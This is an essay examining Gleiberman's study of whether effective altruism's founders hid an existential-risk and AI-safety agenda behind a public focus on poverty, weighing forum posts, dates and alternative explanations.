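Journalists and critics have told much the same story about the whole movement. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes how the movement's ideas about the best way to change the world evolved as it grew. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, calls longtermism an outgrowth of a programme that originally dealt with poverty and factory farming.

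### Gleiberman's evidence

Gleiberman followed the movement online for four years without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 texts and based her paper on 4,836 of them. They included websites, financial statements, talks and podcasts, and 1,197 came from three forums: the movement's own, LessWrong and Felicifia. She used web archives to recover pages that organisations had changed or deleted. She did no interviews because the Centre for Effective Altruism advises members to consult it before giving them, and because she expected people to be more candid with one another than with her.

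This was a sensible way to find out what people thought ten years earlier, since hindsight cannot alter a post from 2011. But people leave a lot out of what they publish, and she prioritized posts by leaders and posts about how to present the movement. Her sample can therefore show that effective altruists discussed their public image, but not how much it influenced them.

She argues that the movement has long had two versions, a public one about poverty and a core one about AI and existential risk, and that it uses the same vague phrases for both. She calls these phrases glittering generalities, a term from a 1939 study of propaganda for words that audiences approve of without asking what the speaker means. One of her examples is "impartiality". Newcomers learn that a child in Africa matters as much as a child next door, while committed members learn that this is also true of a person born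 in a million years. People who have accepted the first idea already use the language of the second, so they accept the second more easily. The Centre for Effective Altruism pictured recruitment as a funnel, with the general public at the wide end and its most committed members at the narrow end.

But the funnel dates from 2018, and many of her frankest quotations are from that year or later, so they are weak evidence of what anybody intended in 2009. Her case about the founders rests on fewer, earlier documents. The most striking is a 2011 conversation on Felicifia between a high-school student and a leader of Giving What We Can, who used the name Utilitymonster, about the organisation that became 80,000 Hours. Utilitymonster thought the organisation was right to present itself to the public as saving lives while it "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". If an excellent opportunity to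 reduce existential risk came up later, the organisation could put resources into it.

In the post, Utilitymonster describes the strategy that Gleiberman alleges and approves of it. Gleiberman does not reveal who Utilitymonster was, and she accepts the writer's claim to be a leader of Giving What We Can partly because others who knew the charity never questioned it. The post shows that somebody senior thought this way, but not that Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead had agreed on a plan. Utilitymonster also seems to have been waiting for an opportunity worth funding, and estimated that only 10 to 15 per cent of the charity's ordinary members were heavily interested in existential risk.

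### Knowing an argument and acting on it

Gleiberman concludes that reducing existential risk was the real purpose of the movement, but that would require the founders to have put it first. Her early evidence mostly shows that they knew about the risk and took it seriously. A person can know an argument and think it absurd, as MacAskill says he did in 2009, or find it plausible and still believe that another cause deserves their money more. A person can also put a cause first and do nothing about it.

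The table gives the earliest date at which there is reasonable evidence for each step.

| | Knew the argument | Took it seriously | Put existential risk first | Gave it work or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2003 | 2008 | Unclear before 2015 | 2008 |
| Beckstead | 2010 | 2010 | 2011, tentatively | 2011 |
| MacAskill | 2009 | 2012 | December 2013 | 2013 |
| Hutchinson | 2014 | 2015 | No evidence | No evidence |

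These dates are for existential risk in general. There is less evidence about when any of them put AI ahead of other threats.

Ord recalled in the acknowledgements of *The Precipice* that Bostrom introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003, and that they had talked about it ever since. Gleiberman adds that they were working together by 2004 and that Bostrom helped to create the first logo for Giving What We Can. Ord therefore knew the argument years before he founded that charity to fight poverty. This does not contradict MacAskill, who was describing only his own change of mind. Ord and Bostrom's best-known joint paper from those years was about human enhancement. Gleiberman treats enhancement as part of the same futurist programme, but the paper is not evidence that Ord wanted donors to fund AI safety.

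Ord had also promised much of his own income to charity, and under the pledge he wrote, members could at first count only gifts that fought poverty. That would have been an expensive way to hide other priorities. He may have thought that his money was better spent on poverty and his research time on extinction. In 2009 a donor could save lives by paying for malaria nets, but there was very little AI safety work to fund, so he could reasonably have given to poverty charities while studying extinction, without changing his mind or hiding anything.

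Beckstead fits Gleiberman's account best. In 2010, when he was already writing about Bostrom's ideas, he helped start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, at Rutgers. In 2011 he won an essay competition at the Future of Humanity Institute with "Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk", which was part of his unfinished dissertation. His dissertation proposal had tentatively put existential risk first. Also in 2011, he appeared in the press as an advocate of giving to the distant poor. He very likely thought another cause was more important than the one he was promoting.

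Even so, a spokesman for a poverty charity would be expected to talk about poverty, and Beckstead soon shared his view on extinction with general readers, in an essay he published with Singer and Wage in August 2013. By then he had also become less sure that practical work on extinction ranked above practical work on aid, since he did not claim this in his finished dissertation.

MacAskill's case is harder to judge. By 2010, according to Gleiberman, he was listing existential risk as a possible cause when he wrote about his organisations on Felicifia. In 2012 he argued on LessWrong that nearly all the benefit of saving a life comes from its effects on the far future. This is close to the central claim of longtermism, and it is hard to believe that he was still indifferent to future people when he wrote it. But he made the argument for utilitarians in particular and used it to defend saving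 lives in poor countries. A person can think the far future matters most and still believe that malaria nets are a good way to improve it. So he may have kept his practical reservation after giving up his moral one.

MacAskill had apparently come round by December 2013, less than five years after his meeting with Ord. He wrote on the movement's forum that month that he would have put $70,000 into the Cambridge existential risk centre if nobody else would pay for the post. Some of his later statements suggest a longer delay. Gleiberman quotes one from 2022 in which MacAskill says that he spent much of his life on "more visceral problems", gives *Doing Good Better* as an example, and then says that the arguments about future generations ultimately won him over. That book came out in 2015, more than a year and a half after the forum statement, so he seems to have changed his mind before he wrote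 it.

Gleiberman quotes a remark from 2012 that newcomers often start with poverty and then find the arguments about existential risk convincing. The remark is compatible with MacAskill having changed his mind, since he says he took this path himself. It helps her case mainly because he was asking people who worried about extinction to fund his charities that year, and the path newcomers often took was one reason they might agree.

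She offers no evidence from the early years that Hutchinson put existential risk first. Neither account includes much about Bostrom, who did not come to the subject of extinction through a poverty charity.

### Whether the founders concealed it

Gleiberman herself writes that the agenda was "hidden in plain sight". Anybody could read Felicifia and LessWrong, where MacAskill posted under his own name, and people who want to keep a plan secret do not usually discuss it on a public website. But the public did not necessarily know about the agenda, because somebody who heard MacAskill on the radio and signed the pledge had no reason to look up what he had written for a few hundred enthusiasts.

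What counts as concealment also depends on what the listener was asked to do. A donor to the Against Malaria Foundation paid for nets, and the nets arrived regardless of what the founders thought about AI. A volunteer who spent years building a local group to fight poverty has a better complaint if the people who recruited her hoped its members would move on to AI, because she would have wanted to know that before she started.

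Some people felt misled. Gleiberman quotes a former employee of an effective altruist organisation who wrote anonymously in 2017 about hearing colleagues say, with a "wink, nod", that poverty was just a way to get people through the door. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, agreed with the focus on the far future but was uneasy that newcomers saw so little of it, and compared the arrangement to a church or a conspiracy. Another member wrote in 2022 that he had taken several years to accept the arguments about existential risk but "never felt duped". Nobody has counted how many people had each experience, and all three accounts date from after 2015.

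Yudkowsky, an ally outside Oxford, wrote more bluntly in 2013 that he regarded the rest of effective altruism as important only because it raised visibility and eventually brought more people to existential risk. He did not run any of the Oxford charities, so his view is not evidence of what their founders wanted. MacAskill's own giving that year is better evidence. He sent half of his donations to charities that he did not think were the best use of money, partly because of how his giving would look, and he explained this in a public post. His giving is close to the pattern Gleiberman describes, in which gifts to the poor are partly good publicity.

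Gleiberman thinks that even Singer misunderstood his younger colleagues and took their interest in extinction for a thought experiment. Yet he had put his name to the 2013 essay, and the last chapter of his 2015 book discusses Bostrom's arguments in some depth, though he called them "the further reaches of conversations" among philosophers. He plainly knew that the others discussed extinction, so if he was mistaken, it was about how highly they ranked it. Gleiberman reports that Singer has expressed growing alarm about longtermism since 2019.

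An effective altruist who discussed her paper on the movement's forum accepted that the ambiguity exists but thought it was inherent in the idea of doing the most good with limited resources. That idea favours malaria charities if nobody can influence the far future, and AI safety if people can influence it and it matters most. This is a fair account of how one definition came to cover both causes without anybody designing it to, but it does not explain why newcomers heard so much more about one of them.

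The founders are better described as choosing what to emphasise than as keeping a secret. Gleiberman writes that she has no doubt everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good. She adds that some deeply involved members still put poverty or animals first.

### Other explanations for the timing

AI rose quickly around 2015, as prominent scientists and businessmen talked about the danger in public and made it less embarrassing to mention. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Musk donated $10 million in January 2015, and Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016. Neither a change of mind nor a hidden plan explains the speed of this rise.

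All of this happened later, so it cannot explain what Beckstead believed in 2011 or what MacAskill wrote in 2013. Money did not attract the first staff either. Ord recalled in his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that jobs in effective altruism originally paid well below market rates, so he could be confident that his colleagues were not there for the money. He is a founder recalling his own side's motives, but the starting salaries of £18,000 in 2012 support his account. The new money could still have changed the organisations later. A charity that wants to grow will do more of whatever funders pay for, even if none of its staff have changed their minds.

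The founders may have said different things on forums and in public because they were waiting for concern about existential risk to become respectable. If so, they should have ranked existential risk highly among friends first and said so openly only after outsiders had endorsed the idea. MacAskill's 2013 forum post and 2015 book fit that pattern, and Gleiberman dates the leaders' more open support for AI safety to about 2016 or 2017. Even then, the idea was not fully respectable. In a 2023 interview, just after the heads of three leading AI companies had signed a statement warning of extinction, Ord said that people would have been skeptical a year earlier of the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence.

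But slow persuasion would also have produced a delay. To tell the two apart, historians would need to know what the founders said in private, and the best place to look would be the trustees' minutes and letters from 2011 to 2013. If the trustees were arguing about whether existential risk deserved money at all, MacAskill's account would look stronger. If they were discussing how soon to tell the public, that would support Gleiberman. She found similar evidence about GiveWell in a recording of a January 2013 board meeting, where Karnofsky said he had never believed that proven programmes were the only way to do the most good, and that GiveWell had had its reasons for starting with them.

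Comparing interest in AI with interest in other risks would help to separate the effect of argument from that of money. Beckstead's argument for the importance of the future applies to engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. If it caused the change, interest in all three should have grown together from about 2013. But if *Superintelligence* or Musk's money caused it, interest in AI should have jumped ahead of interest in the other two in 2014 or 2015.

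Gleiberman quotes the movement's 2017 survey, which found that newcomers typically began with poverty and that AI appealed to people more with time. Her sources treat this as evidence that members changed their minds, but some of the shift could come from people leaving. Suppose that 80 of 100 newcomers favour poverty and 20 favour AI. If 60 of the poverty supporters leave and nobody changes their mind, AI's share rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Gleiberman thinks that many people who resisted the emphasis on AI have drifted away since 2018. Only a survey that followed the same people, including those who left, could show how many of them were persuaded by argument.

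### What Ord and MacAskill do now

Mounk describes MacAskill as a senior research fellow at Forethought in the podcast interview *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, where the two discussed whether AI is a danger to humanity. Forethought's recent publications include the 2026 critique of Bostrom's maxipok rule.

Ord is a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and sits on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI. He studies risks that could destroy humanity's long-term potential, especially how the world should balance the dangers of AI against its benefits. By 2023 he had reduced his role in effective altruism to make time for this work, and he had been visiting the AI company DeepMind for most of a decade. His profile at the initiative still includes his founding of Giving What We Can, whose 8,000 members have given more than $300 million to charity.
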